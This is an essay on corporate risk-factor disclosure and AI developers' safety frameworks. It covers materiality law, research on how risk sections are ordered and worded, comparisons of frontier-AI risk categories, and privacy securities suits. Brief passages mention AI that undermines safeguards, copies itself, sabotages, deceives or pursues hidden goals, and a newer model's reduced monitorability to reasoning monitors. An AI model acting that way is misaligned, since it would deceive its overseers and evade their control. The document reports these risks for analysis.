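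Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 it agreed to a takeover by Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued because they had missed the higher price. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on price and structure.

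The Court rejected this fixed rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be, considering everything else the company does. A court can judge the likelihood of a merger from board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and the negotiations. It can judge the magnitude from the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price.

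Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 and a buyer might pay $45. If the chance of a deal is 10 percent, the talks are worth $1.50 a share, or 5 percent of the current price, and most investors would want to know about them. Suppose the company also has a 60 percent chance of losing a customer who accounts for 0.2 percent of its value. This loss is far more likely than the deal, but its expected cost is only 0.12 percent of the company's value.

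NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes the materiality test as probability multiplied by magnitude. The Court spoke of balancing the two and set no figure above which an event becomes material. A company that applies the test to its risk factors doesn't have to publish its estimates or even write them down. The test also determines only whether a risk is important enough to disclose, so a company can apply it correctly to 30 risks without comparing them.

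### How a company's list gets its order

Law firms advising on risk factors generally assume that the company already has a list. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* tells companies to update theirs for recent economic, political, technological and regulatory developments. A lawyer typically starts from last year's text, checks what competitors have added, and asks managers what has changed.

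Much of the list therefore carries over from year to year. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, by Matthew Lyle, Edward Riedl and Federico Siano, covers 33,797 annual reports filed from 2006 through 2019, which had an average of 32 risk factors each. The fifth of companies that changed their lists most added or removed about 16 risks a year, while the fifth that changed them least added or removed less than one. This way of drafting is good at keeping risks that somebody has already thought of, but less good at finding a danger that neither the company nor its competitors have listed, such as a pandemic before 2020.

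Until 2020, Item 105 required companies to discuss their "most significant" risks, so they had to compare one risk with another. The SEC then changed the standard to "material" risks, hoping for shorter sections better tailored to each company. Chevron and others replied that the change probably wouldn't shorten the sections much.

During the same reform, the SEC asked whether companies should have to list their most significant risks first. Several commenters, including the Council of Institutional Investors, supported the idea. The Society for Corporate Governance opposed it, arguing that many risks are hard to quantify, often equally serious and constantly changing, and that companies could be sued over the order they chose. The SEC left the order to companies. European Union prospectus rules, by contrast, require issuers to order risks according to their own assessment of them.

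The SEC required companies to group their risks under headings, and General Motors objected that this would prevent companies from listing risks in order of materiality. Suppose a company's three biggest risks are, in order, a lawsuit, the collapse of a supplier and a new regulation. If the lawsuit and the regulation both go under "Legal", the regulation will appear before the supplier's collapse even though it matters less. A review of Silicon Valley companies published on JD Supra found that 74 percent of filings already had headings before the requirement, but 73 percent of the companies that used them had three or fewer.

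Two parts of the 2020 rule come closer to requiring a ranking. Companies must put general risks last, and the Society for Corporate Governance worried in a comment that investors would see these as second-class. A company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must also summarize the "principal" ones. The property trade group Nareit complained that this would effectively force companies to rank their risks. The SEC answered that a company may prioritize some risks in the summary and omit others. Its staff estimated that about 40 percent of filers had sections long enough to need a summary.

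Readers can look in the summary for the risks a company considers most important. But a two-page summary has room for about 30 short bullets, so a company with an average number of risks could list them all instead of choosing.

### What a risk's position predicts

Companies can list their risks in almost any order, but legal guides have long advised them to begin with the most important. Lexis Practice Advisor gave this advice before the 2020 changes, while noting that the rule did not explicitly require it. Researchers can test whether companies follow it sincerely.

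Lyle and his colleagues used option prices to study changes in the list. Investors can use options to protect against large moves in a share price, and they usually pay more for this protection than later price moves justify. The excess, called the variance risk premium, tends to be larger when investors are less sure how volatile the shares will be.

The researchers compared companies that had changed many risk factors with companies that had changed few, matching them on industry, size, profitability, past volatility and several other characteristics. For a typical company with few changes, option prices implied about 58 percent more variance (a standard measure of volatility) than actually followed, compared with about 51 percent for one with many changes. The difference was somewhat smaller after further adjustments. Changes in the number of words in the risk section had no clear relationship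 with the gap between implied and actual variance.

In a later summary of the study, Lyle, Riedl and Siano reported that the effect was greatest for risks that had moved the most places in the list since the previous year. A large move therefore predicts a lower premium, which suggests that investors have become more certain about how risky the company is. They may have become more certain that it is in serious trouble, so a lower premium doesn't necessarily mean the company is safe.

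A risk's rank often shifts slightly because of changes elsewhere in the list. In one example from the study, Chevron listed political instability fifth in 2010 and sixth in 2011 because it had inserted a new risk, about the hazards of its operations, in fourth place. Nothing in the list suggests that the company had become less worried about political instability. A jump of 15 places is harder to explain this way, though a company can also move whole groups of risks when it reorganizes its headings.

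Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2026), in *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K*, tested whether the position of credit risk and goodwill risk in a filing predicts the harm. Goodwill is the amount a company pays for another business above the value of that business's identifiable assets, and the company has to write it down if the purchase loses enough value.

Companies that placed these risks nearer the top were more likely to suffer credit downgrades, bankruptcy or goodwill write-downs. A risk's position helped predict these events even after the researchers accounted for the text of the disclosures and common measures of financial risk, and it was more informative when there was more uncertainty about a company.

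This is the best evidence that the order of a risk section is more than habit. It also suggests that lawyers, who have little legal reason to put the worst risk first, do not determine everything in the section. Chin and colleagues point out that the threat of lawsuits constrains the order of the risks less than the text. Managers may therefore be able to use the order to show what worries them, even when lawyers have made the wording cautious.

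If one company lists credit risk third and a similar company lists it twenty-fifth, the first is probably in more danger of a downgrade. But the study doesn't establish that the third risk on a company's list is more serious than the fourth. Credit problems and goodwill write-downs appear clearly in public records and hurt the company's own investors, so the order may be less reliable for risks that are harder to observe or that mainly threaten other people.

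### How AI developers choose their categories

Developers of advanced AI list far fewer risks than the average company does, and OpenAI has published an unusually explicit rule for choosing them. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, it says that it will track a dangerous capability if the possible harm meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way in which advanced AI would cause the harm.
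- **Measurable:** It can test for abilities that closely track the danger.
- **Severe:** The harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
- **Net new:** People could not already cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or as cheaply with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** The harm would be felt at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it had begun.

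Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put several other dangers into "research categories" that it studies but doesn't track in the same way. These include models that undermine their safeguards or copy themselves without permission. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a category in the first edition, and said it would handle that risk through other policies.

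The criteria explain some omissions well. If AI gradually put millions of people out of work, the damage could be enormous, but it would probably fail the last criterion because governments would have time to respond. The requirement that a danger be measurable is harder to defend. A company can't set a useful threshold for a danger it can't test for, but the lack of a test doesn't make the danger smaller. The research categories partly address this by listing such dangers separately.

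The five criteria don't include how probable the harm is. A harm has to be plausible, but a plausible event could have a 10 percent or a 0.001 percent chance of happening. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept. The researchers warn that a developer without a stated limit still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine that decision.

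The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to always assess four "systemic" risks and to search for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A signatory must then look for other systemic risks from its model. It begins with possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It considers what it knows about the model and similar ones, and information from regulators. To decide which of these risks are systemic, it considers, for example, whether the harm depends on the abilities of the most advanced models, whether it could spread widely, how fast it would develop and whether anyone could reverse it.

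The table compares the code with three developers' frameworks. Anthropic's categories come from the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Included, with novel weapons treated separately | Included | Named |
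| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No separate category | Included | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate category | Included | Named |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Included | Included | A capability to consider when looking for risks |
| AI that resists or undermines human control | Research categories | Included, as sabotage by AI | Included, with a more exploratory approach | Named |
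| Manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior | No longer tracked | No separate category | Included | Named |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not named, but possible through the wider search |

The developers agree most about weapons and AI research, and less about manipulation, which Google DeepMind tracks and OpenAI removed from its framework. A gap in the table means that the framework has no threshold for that risk that would commit the developer to act. The developer may still address the risk in other ways. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities, for example, and all three companies have policies on privacy.

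The code's wider search is meant to catch risks that a fixed list would miss, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They also found that developers' plans for preventing a loss of control were badly underdeveloped and often described research the developers hoped to do. A developer can therefore list a risk without having much of a plan for dealing with it.

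Adding a risk factor to a corporate filing costs little and may protect the company in court, so companies have reason to list many. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because tracking another risk category can require months of testing and delay a profitable model. Readers therefore have reason to suspect that corporate risk sections include too much and that safety frameworks include too little.

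### What experts worry about

A developer could defend a short list by showing that independent experts would choose the same risks. The closest large survey, the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides only limited evidence of what experts would choose. Pew asked about 1,000 AI experts in the United States how concerned they were about several possible effects of AI. Seventy percent were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 55 percent about biased decisions, and 25 percent about job losses.

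The risks near the top of the experts' answers to Pew are not the ones that developers track. But Pew asked about everyday effects and did not ask the experts to compare them with engineered diseases or a loss of control. Concern also combines how likely a harm seems with how bad it would be. An expert could be very concerned about false information because it is already common, and still think that a safety framework should focus on rarer and much deadlier events.

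The survey is therefore weak evidence that developers have chosen the wrong risks. It does show how much any ranking depends on which risks its designers include. A more useful survey would combine the developers' categories and the omitted risks in one list, and have experts rate the probability and severity of each separately.

### When shareholders and the public would rank risks differently

Even with complete information, a company might rank its risks differently for shareholders than for the public. Suppose a firm is worth $100 billion and faces two risks over the next year. Risk A, a lost lawsuit, has a 20 percent chance of costing it $5 billion. Risk B, a catastrophe caused by its AI model, has a 0.5 percent chance of destroying the firm and doing $2 trillion of harm to other people.

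| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 0.5% |
| Shareholders' loss if it happens | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Other people's loss if it happens | None | $2,000 billion |
| Shareholders' expected loss | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Everyone's expected loss | $1 billion | $10.5 billion |

Shareholders expect to lose twice as much from the lawsuit as from the catastrophe, but for everyone together, the catastrophe is more than ten times as bad. The order reverses because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Victims could sue the firm for $2,000 billion, but they could collect no more than the firm had, and the law generally doesn't let them collect the rest from shareholders.

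The firm could therefore honestly put the lawsuit first in its prospectus and the catastrophe first in its safety framework. The prospectus would include both risks, because even a 0.5 percent chance of losing the whole investment is material. But it would be a poor guide to which risk the public should want the firm to reduce.

The difference also affects whether the firm would pay for safeguards. Suppose spending $1 billion on them would halve the chance of the catastrophe. Shareholders' expected loss would fall by only $0.25 billion, so the spending would not be worthwhile for them, even though the total expected loss to everyone, including shareholders, would fall by $5.25 billion.

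Real shareholders may have more to lose than the example assumes. Someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies through a pension fund would also lose money if the catastrophe damaged the other companies, and would suffer from it personally like anyone else. They might well want the firm to buy the safeguards. However, Item 105 concerns what makes an investment in this firm risky, so losses on the shareholder's other investments wouldn't count.

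### When nobody knows the probabilities

The example gives the catastrophe a probability of exactly 0.5 percent, which nobody could know. In *Basic*, a court could estimate the chance of a merger from what directors and bankers had done. There have been enough lawsuits for a lawyer to make a reasonable guess about the next one. There is no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

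The catastrophe is the bigger risk for shareholders if its probability is above 1 percent, and for everyone together if it is above about 0.05 percent. If all reasonable estimates fall between these figures, the ranking for shareholders will differ from the ranking for everyone, whichever estimate is right. If the estimates run from 0.01 to 5 percent, the expected loss to everyone could be anywhere from $0.21 billion to $105 billion, and either risk could come first in either ranking.

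Asking experts can narrow the range, but the result depends on the method used to combine their answers. Suppose four experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 percent and a fifth puts it at 2.5 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, which would make the lawsuit the bigger risk for everyone. The average is about 0.5 percent, which would make the catastrophe about ten times worse than the lawsuit. A developer who wants to reassure readers and a critic who wants to alarm them could each choose the method that gives the answer they want.

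Researchers have tried to put numbers on some AI risks. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. These are informed guesses that can't be checked against a long record of such epidemics. But readers can learn from them that the experts thought a particular ability would make the danger about five times greater, which they couldn't learn from a statement that the risk is "plausible".

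OpenAI's criteria include any plausible harm that is severe enough and meets the other conditions, without requiring a probability estimate. A company therefore can't remove a catastrophe from its list just by adopting a very low estimate. But someone still has to decide what is plausible, and that decision may rest on an unstated guess about probability. The criteria also give no reason to spend more on one tracked category than another. Publishing a probability range for each risk, with the reasons for it, would let readers see how much of the ranking depends on judgment.

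### How to tell whether an order is sincere

A published order of risks is sincere if it matches what its writers believe. A sincere order can still be wrong, since managers can misjudge which risk is worst. Sincerity also has to be judged by the document's purpose, because the firm in the example could sincerely publish two different orders for two different purposes.

Later events can help show whether the order of a company's risks reflects what its managers know. Chin and colleagues' findings suggest that it does for credit and goodwill risks. Researchers could strengthen the case by checking when companies changed the order. If companies typically move cyberattacks up the list before they suffer one, managers are probably revealing a concern. Readers learn little new if companies do so only after newspapers have reported an attack. Researchers would also have to rule out that a company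 had simply copied the order from a competitor or kept it from the year before.

Internal documents would be more direct evidence. Many large companies keep a risk register, a private list of risks with estimates of their likelihood and impact. A reviewer could compare the register the board saw in January with the risk section the company published in February. If the board's biggest concern was twentieth in the public list, the company would need to explain the difference. Spending would also be informative, since a company that calls cyberattacks its greatest danger but cuts its security budget may not believe its own disclosure.

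Safety frameworks usually don't rank their risk categories, so it matters more whether the developer chose them sincerely. To judge this, a reviewer could look at which dangers staff proposed to track, why some were rejected, and how much money and computing power the developer uses to test for each one. It would be suspicious if a developer dropped a category just as its models were about to reach a threshold that would delay their release.

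OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its risk categories shows why such evidence is needed. The company rated its o1 model a "Medium" risk for persuasion in 2024 and removed the category the following year. This history fits two explanations. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a higher rating for a later model, although a Medium rating did not prevent a release. It could also reasonably have concluded that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria. Internal forecasts of how persuasive the next models would be, written before OpenAI dropped the category, would help distinguish between these explanations.

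## Whether shorter and more specific text tells readers more

Critics often complain that risk disclosures are long and vague, which are separate problems. A long document may contain a useful warning that readers miss, while a generic one contains no useful warning at any length. A rule that cut every risk section to three pages might solve the first problem, but it would do little about the second.

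### Counting names, dates and amounts

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the risk sections of annual reports are. They used software to count seven kinds of term (people, places, organizations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates), then divided the count by the number of words in the section, excluding filler words such as "of" and "the". Across 14,865 reports filed from 2006 through 2011, risk sections scored about 5 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for the rest of the report.

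The table scores four invented sentences from a furniture maker, counting each name, date or amount once.

| Sentence | Specific terms | Words without filler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We depend on a limited number of suppliers, and the loss of any of them could harm our business." | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| "Harlow Coatings in Fresno supplies 80 percent of our varnish under a contract that ends in June 2027." | 4 | 11 | 36% |
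| "We opened in Portland on March 3, 1998, and still depend on suppliers." | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| "Our only varnish supplier is closing, and we have not found another." | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The measure works well on the first two sentences, which describe the same risk. But the company could score 25 percent by adding its founding date to a generic warning, and the most alarming sentence in the table scores zero. A company could also raise its score by deleting text. If a section has 100 specific terms in 2,000 words, cutting 1,000 generic words doubles the score from 5 to 10 percent without telling readers anything new.

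Hope and colleagues checked the measure against human judgment by asking accounting students to rate 95 risk sections from 1 to 5. The correlation between the students' ratings and the software's scores was moderate, at 0.51. The researchers got similar results when they counted specific terms without dividing by length, so the effect of deleting text on the score doesn't explain their findings. Companies had no reason to pad their filings with dates in those years because nobody was scoring them, but they might start if a regulator adopted the measure.

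Two of the filings that the researchers reproduce illustrate the scores. Williams Controls, which made parts for trucks and buses, scored high in December 2007. It named its five largest customers and gave each one's share of sales for three years, including 17 percent for Volvo. The manufacturer Tennant scored low in March 2010. It said it bought some components from a single supplier but identified neither the supplier nor the components. However, a high score for a whole section does not mean that every warning in it is specific. Williams didn't name its suppliers either, and its warning about them could have come from almost any manufacturer.

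### How investors and analysts responded

Specific text can reassure investors or alarm them, so Hope and colleagues measured how far the share price moved in either direction over the three days around each filing. They adjusted for market-wide movements and for the company's size, debt, recent earnings news and many other differences. When the specificity score was one standard deviation higher, the price moved an extra 0.08 percentage points, a small effect compared with the average move of 4 percent. Trading volume was about 2 percent higher, though the evidence for this was weaker.

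Sums of money and dates accounted for most of the effect. Names of people, places and organizations, taken together, had no clear effect. Cazier and colleagues found that companies with less specific text did better in court, but that result came mostly from names. If both findings are right, a company could give investors the most useful details, sums and dates, with fairly little added legal risk.

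The shares of companies that write specifically might simply move more around every filing. To check this, the researchers compared each company's 2006 specificity score with the price moves around its filings from 2001 through 2004, before the SEC required the risk section. They found no clear relationship. This is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the earlier sample was less than a third as large and the estimate was still positive, at a bit under half its later size.

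The other evidence comes from Morgan Stanley, which since 2007 has required its analysts to publish three valuations for a share: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. If analysts can tell which companies are hard to predict, the base case should be less accurate for companies with a wide gap between the bull and bear cases.

Hope and colleagues tested this on 627 observations from the most specific and least specific fifths of companies. A gap 10 percentage points wider was associated with a later error about 1.6 points larger among the most specific companies and about 0.5 points larger among the least specific. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So analysts apparently had a useful sense of the risk only when the company described it specifically. The sample is small and comes from one bank, and companies that write specifically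 may be easier to understand in other ways.

These results support the claim that specific wording informs readers better than generic wording. However, the researchers assumed that companies can withhold details but cannot publish false ones. An exact but wrong figure would score as well as a correct one.

### How long risk sections became

In the same study, the average risk section grew 44 percent, from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011. The specificity score fell over the same period, from 5.57 to 5.22 percent. These figures imply that the number of specific terms rose by about 35 percent, so readers in 2011 got more details than readers in 2006 but had to find them in a section that was 44 percent longer.

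At 240 words a minute, the average section in 2011 would take 25 minutes to read. An investor who follows 40 companies would need about 17 hours a year, which is tedious but manageable for a professional. There is also no sign in Hope and colleagues' results that length obscured the news. A one-standard-deviation increase in the length of the whole annual report was associated with an extra price move of roughly 0.2 percentage points, more than twice the effect of specificity. Longer reports may come from companies with more to report, so this doesn't show that adding words helps.

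Changes over time are harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Beatty and colleagues found that stock, option and bond markets all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures in 2006–2008, but that the reactions were significantly weaker in 2009–2014.

Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from new disclosures and, in the options and debt markets, also from ones that companies had dropped since the previous year. Repeated text did not drive it. A critic of length would have expected otherwise, because companies rarely delete old paragraphs. New paragraphs may still be the best part of the section to read, but they became less useful, which qualifies the advice to concentrate on them.

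Beatty and colleagues also compared the disclosures with each company's Altman Z-score, a standard estimate of how close a company is to bankruptcy based on its accounts, and found that the connection between disclosures and future bankruptcy risk had weakened too. This can't be explained by readers missing new paragraphs among the accumulated text, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone read the disclosures. It suggests that the disclosures themselves had become a poorer guide to risk, as one would expect if companies were copying one another's warnings, which they later did with Covid-19.

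The first period ended with the financial crisis, when hidden risks suddenly became very important, so markets may have reacted unusually strongly to any news about them. A study that began in calmer years might have found a smaller decline.

### What changed wording predicts

The best evidence that readers miss things comes from *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020). They compared the wording of US companies' annual and quarterly filings over time, then calculated the returns from buying shares in companies whose wording had changed little and betting against companies whose wording had changed a lot. The strategy earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than standard measures of risk would explain, or over 22 percent a year. Changes in annual reports also predicted later earnings, profits, news announcements and bankruptcies.

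Share prices did not react when the companies published the changed filings. The losses came later, and Cohen and colleagues concluded from this delay that investors were not paying attention. Apparently too few investors compared each filing with the previous year's, although both were public.

This supports the claim that length hides information, but the information was in the difference between two documents, so a reader who read all of the new one could still have missed it. Such differences are probably hard to spot, since Nelson and Pritchard found that companies typically repeated most of their risk text from one year to the next. Marking the changes might therefore help readers more than cutting words.

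The 22 percent return is the highest among several versions of the strategy. The study also covers whole filings, so it doesn't show how much of the return came from risk factors. The result seems to conflict with the studies that found price moves within days of a filing, but those studies measured different things, such as the number of risk words or specific terms. Investors may notice a startling figure but overlook a rewritten paragraph. Prices could also move a little at once and much more later.

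### Longer system cards

Some system cards have grown longer too. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was 60 pages long. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 43 pages in February 2025, and its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages three months later. Three cards from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and page counts depend on layout and on how many models a card covers.

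The content of the added pages matters more than their number. Much of the new material in Anthropic's longer card covered how the models behave, including whether they deceive people or pursue hidden goals, and one section considered the models' possible welfare. By September 2026, OpenAI's card for Astra included results from Irregular, Apollo and AISI, along with experiments on whether a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning. GPT-4's card had no such experiments because GPT-4 did not write out its reasoning before answering the way newer models do.

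Longer system cards mostly add test results, while a company can lengthen its risk section just by adding warnings. Extra length is therefore more likely to improve a system card than a risk section. Critics of system cards mainly object to missing information, such as how many attempts a model had at a task, and developers would have to lengthen the cards to include it.

Readers of a long document could still miss a bad result among many good ones. Journalists prominently reported the drop in Astra's monitorability, but a hospital manager with an hour to choose a product might have missed it, especially if they had read only the launch announcement.

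Hope and colleagues' measure would be of little use for judging system cards, which are full of model names, dates and percentages. A card would score well even if it left out the conditions readers need to interpret the percentages.

### Whether language models make length harmless

A language model can read a long document in seconds, compare it with last year's and list the differences. This should remove much of the effort that Cohen and colleagues identified. Researchers have begun to use such models to find what human readers miss.

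According to the investment firm Alpha Architect, Costello, Levy and Nikolaev trained a language model on many companies' disclosures, then trained a separate version further on each company's past filings. Each version can predict how its company usually writes. The worse it predicts a passage, the more likely the passage is to contain new information.

In information theory, a word's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability a model gives the word. If a company repeats a 20-word sentence and the model gives each word a probability of 90 percent, the sentence carries about 3 bits. A new 20-word sentence carries about 86 bits if the model gives each word a probability of only 5 percent. An investor could use software to highlight the new sentence and skip the repeated one.

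Text that is hard for a model to predict isn't always important, though. The furniture maker's founding date would also be hard to predict for a model that had never seen it. A model trained only on filings would count a lawsuit as new even if newspapers had covered it widely.

Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, tested whether share prices already reflect what the public can read. They used twelve versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 through 2025. Each version was trained only on text published before a fixed date, so it served as a rough summary of public knowledge at that time. The researchers used each version to score the outlook of roughly 7,000 US shares.

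Shares with better scores had higher returns over the following month, and analysts tended to raise their estimates for them. This held after the researchers adjusted for how the market already valued the shares. If investors had fully absorbed the public text, the scores should not have predicted anything.

The link with returns was stronger for companies that many analysts follow. Lehner and Lopez-Lira therefore doubt that neglect is the main problem. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they blame the difficulty of combining qualitative information scattered across many documents. If the difficulty is in combining hundreds of documents, a disclosure rule that shortens one of them will help investors very little.

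The study can't show how much of what the models learned came from risk sections, because the models learned from all kinds of public text. It also covers years when investors could already use such models themselves. The results combine all the years, but they don't suggest that machine reading has made all public text easy to use.

A model can find the one new sentence in 40 pages, but it can't identify a company's varnish supplier if the company wrote only "a limited number of suppliers". Machine reading therefore weakens the case for short documents much more than the case for specific ones. It helps less if readers rely on a summary without checking it, since the summary can leave out an unusual sentence that matters.

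### What specific text can cost

Companies have good reasons to be vague about some things. A competitor who learns that Harlow's contract ends in June 2027 could offer Harlow a better one. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spend more on research and development (R&D), and so presumably have more to hide, write less specific risk factors. They also found that investors responded clearly to specific text only when the company reported no R&D spending.

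The difference in wording was small, however. A company whose yearly R&D spending equals 13 percent of its assets spends a larger share than about nine in ten companies, yet it would score only an estimated 0.16 percentage points lower than a similar company with no R&D spending. Companies do leave things out for fear of competitors, but on this evidence that fear explains little of the vagueness in the average risk section.

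*Does Mandatory Risk Disclosure Harm Corporate Innovation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) raises the broader objection that a company can describe how an ambitious project might fail more easily than it can show what success would be worth. If a rule required more detail about the dangers, investors might pass over an early cancer treatment for something safer but less valuable. But the article also notes that better disclosure can make capital cheaper, leaving companies more money for research.

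Attackers are a more serious concern than competitors when the risk is a security weakness. The company with the unreplaced billing system would be foolish to publish the software's version number. It could still tell investors that intruders got in last March, what share of its customers the system serves and when it expects to replace the system. These details help investors judge the risk and would help an intruder much less. A company can sometimes delay publishing details that would help both investors and intruders, as OpenAI did when it withheld the browser's name until its makers had fixed the flaws.

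Courts have been more lenient toward broad warnings, but shareholders can also sue over vagueness. In September 2015, investors filed a class action against the online furniture seller Wayfair for discussing competition in its risk factors without naming its competitor Overstock. Hope and colleagues take the suit as a sign that investors consider such names material, although filing a claim does not show that a court would agree.

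### An experiment that would separate the two

Studies of real filings can't easily separate the effects of length and specificity, because companies choose both. A company in trouble, for example, may write disclosures that are both longer and more specific. An experiment could vary length and specificity independently.

Researchers could take old risk sections from companies whose later history is known, disguise the names and write four versions of each: short and generic, short and specific, long and generic, long and specific. All four would cover the same main risks in the same order, and the long versions would add only standard warnings with no new facts. The researchers would then give each professional investor one version at random and ask how likely particular events were, such as a serious cyberattack within a year.

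In the billing-system example, learning of the break-in should raise a reader's estimate from 10 to 40 percent. Suppose every reader notices the break-in in the short version but half miss it in the long one.

| Average estimate of an attack | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10% | 10% |
| Specific | 40% | 25% |

In this case, length does harm only when the text contains useful information. Shortening the generic version would save readers time but not improve their estimates. If the long, specific version also produced estimates near 40 percent, length would mainly be an inconvenience. The researchers could also give some readers a language model to see whether it closes the gap between 25 and 40 percent.

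The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes a study that tests whether the SEC's required two-page summary improves investors' judgments, and whether linking each risk to the related lines of the financial statements might work better. Both methods are meant to help readers find and use what a company has already written, but neither would add facts to a generic warning.

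A laboratory experiment still wouldn't show how companies would respond to a limit on length. A lawyer who had to cut 30 pages to ten might remove the boilerplate, or might keep it for legal protection and remove the awkward details. In *Investors Prefer It When Corporations Are Specific about the Risk They Face*, Waikar reports that Danqi Hu, one of the researchers who developed the specificity measure, thinks shorter filings would make specific text even more important. To learn which text companies would cut, the SEC would have to impose a limit on some randomly chosen companies and compare their filings with those of the rest.

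## Whether liability and outside review make the statements reliable

Hope and colleagues assumed that a company can leave details out of its risk section but cannot publish false ones. Most readers have to make a similar assumption because they can't inspect the company themselves. That assumption is safe only if someone can punish a false statement or catch it before readers rely on it.

A risk factor can easily mislead by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Suppose the company whose billing system was breached in March writes in its next filing that a breach "could" harm its business. The sentence is literally true, but a reader would probably infer that no breach had happened yet. SEC Rule 10b-5 bans false statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. It doesn't require a company to disclose everything investors would like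 to know, so courts have to decide what a reasonable investor would infer from "could".

### Warnings about things that had already happened

Rhode Island's public pension fund sued Google's parent company over Google+, a social network that Google later closed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on the case in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). It was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so it took the fund's allegations as true.

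According to the fund, Google discovered in March 2018 that a three-year-old bug had let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could only estimate that the bug had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would immediately attract regulators and that it "almost guarantees" that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. Pichai allegedly approved a plan to keep the bug secret.

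Alphabet had warned in its last annual report that concerns about its privacy practices "could damage our reputation". In its quarterly reports of April and July 2018, it referred investors to those risk factors and wrote that they had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days.

The court let the claim over the two quarterly reports go ahead. It held that a warning about what "could" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows that it already has. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing, that the bug had exposed no financial or medical data, and that its revenue had kept growing. The judges replied that Google's business depends on trust, so fixing the bug did not remove the danger to the company once people found out. The memo had also described other weaknesses. Alphabet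 settled the case for $350 million in 2024.

The Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) concerned a personality quiz that about 250,000 Facebook users took. The quiz's creator, the academic Aleksandr Kogan, harvested data on more than 30 million people, most of whom had not consented. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the data to score American voters' personalities.

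Facebook employees noticed Cambridge Analytica in September 2015, and that December an executive told the firm that it had broken Facebook's rules. In June 2016, according to the shareholders, Facebook learned that the firm had received more data than it had admitted. The firm's chief executive then refused to certify that it had deleted everything. In February 2017, Facebook warned in its annual report that failing to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data" and harm its business. The wider public learned of the misuse in March 2018.

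Two of the three judges found that the shareholders had adequately alleged a misleading statement, because Facebook had presented as "purely hypothetical" a risk that had already come true. They held that the statement could be misleading even if Facebook did not yet know how badly its reputation would suffer. They left the other elements of the claim to the trial court, including whether anyone had intended to deceive investors, so they did not decide whether Facebook had committed fraud.

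### Whether a risk factor only looks forward

The third judge, Patrick Bumatay, disagreed about what the warning meant. A sentence such as "improper access to data could harm our reputation" involves two events, the access and the harm. The majority thought a reasonable investor would take both as hypothetical. Bumatay thought the warning was only about the harm, which was still uncertain in February 2017, and that Facebook had not claimed to be free of breaches. He also pointed out that Facebook had written in the same section that hacking had "occurred on our systems in the past".

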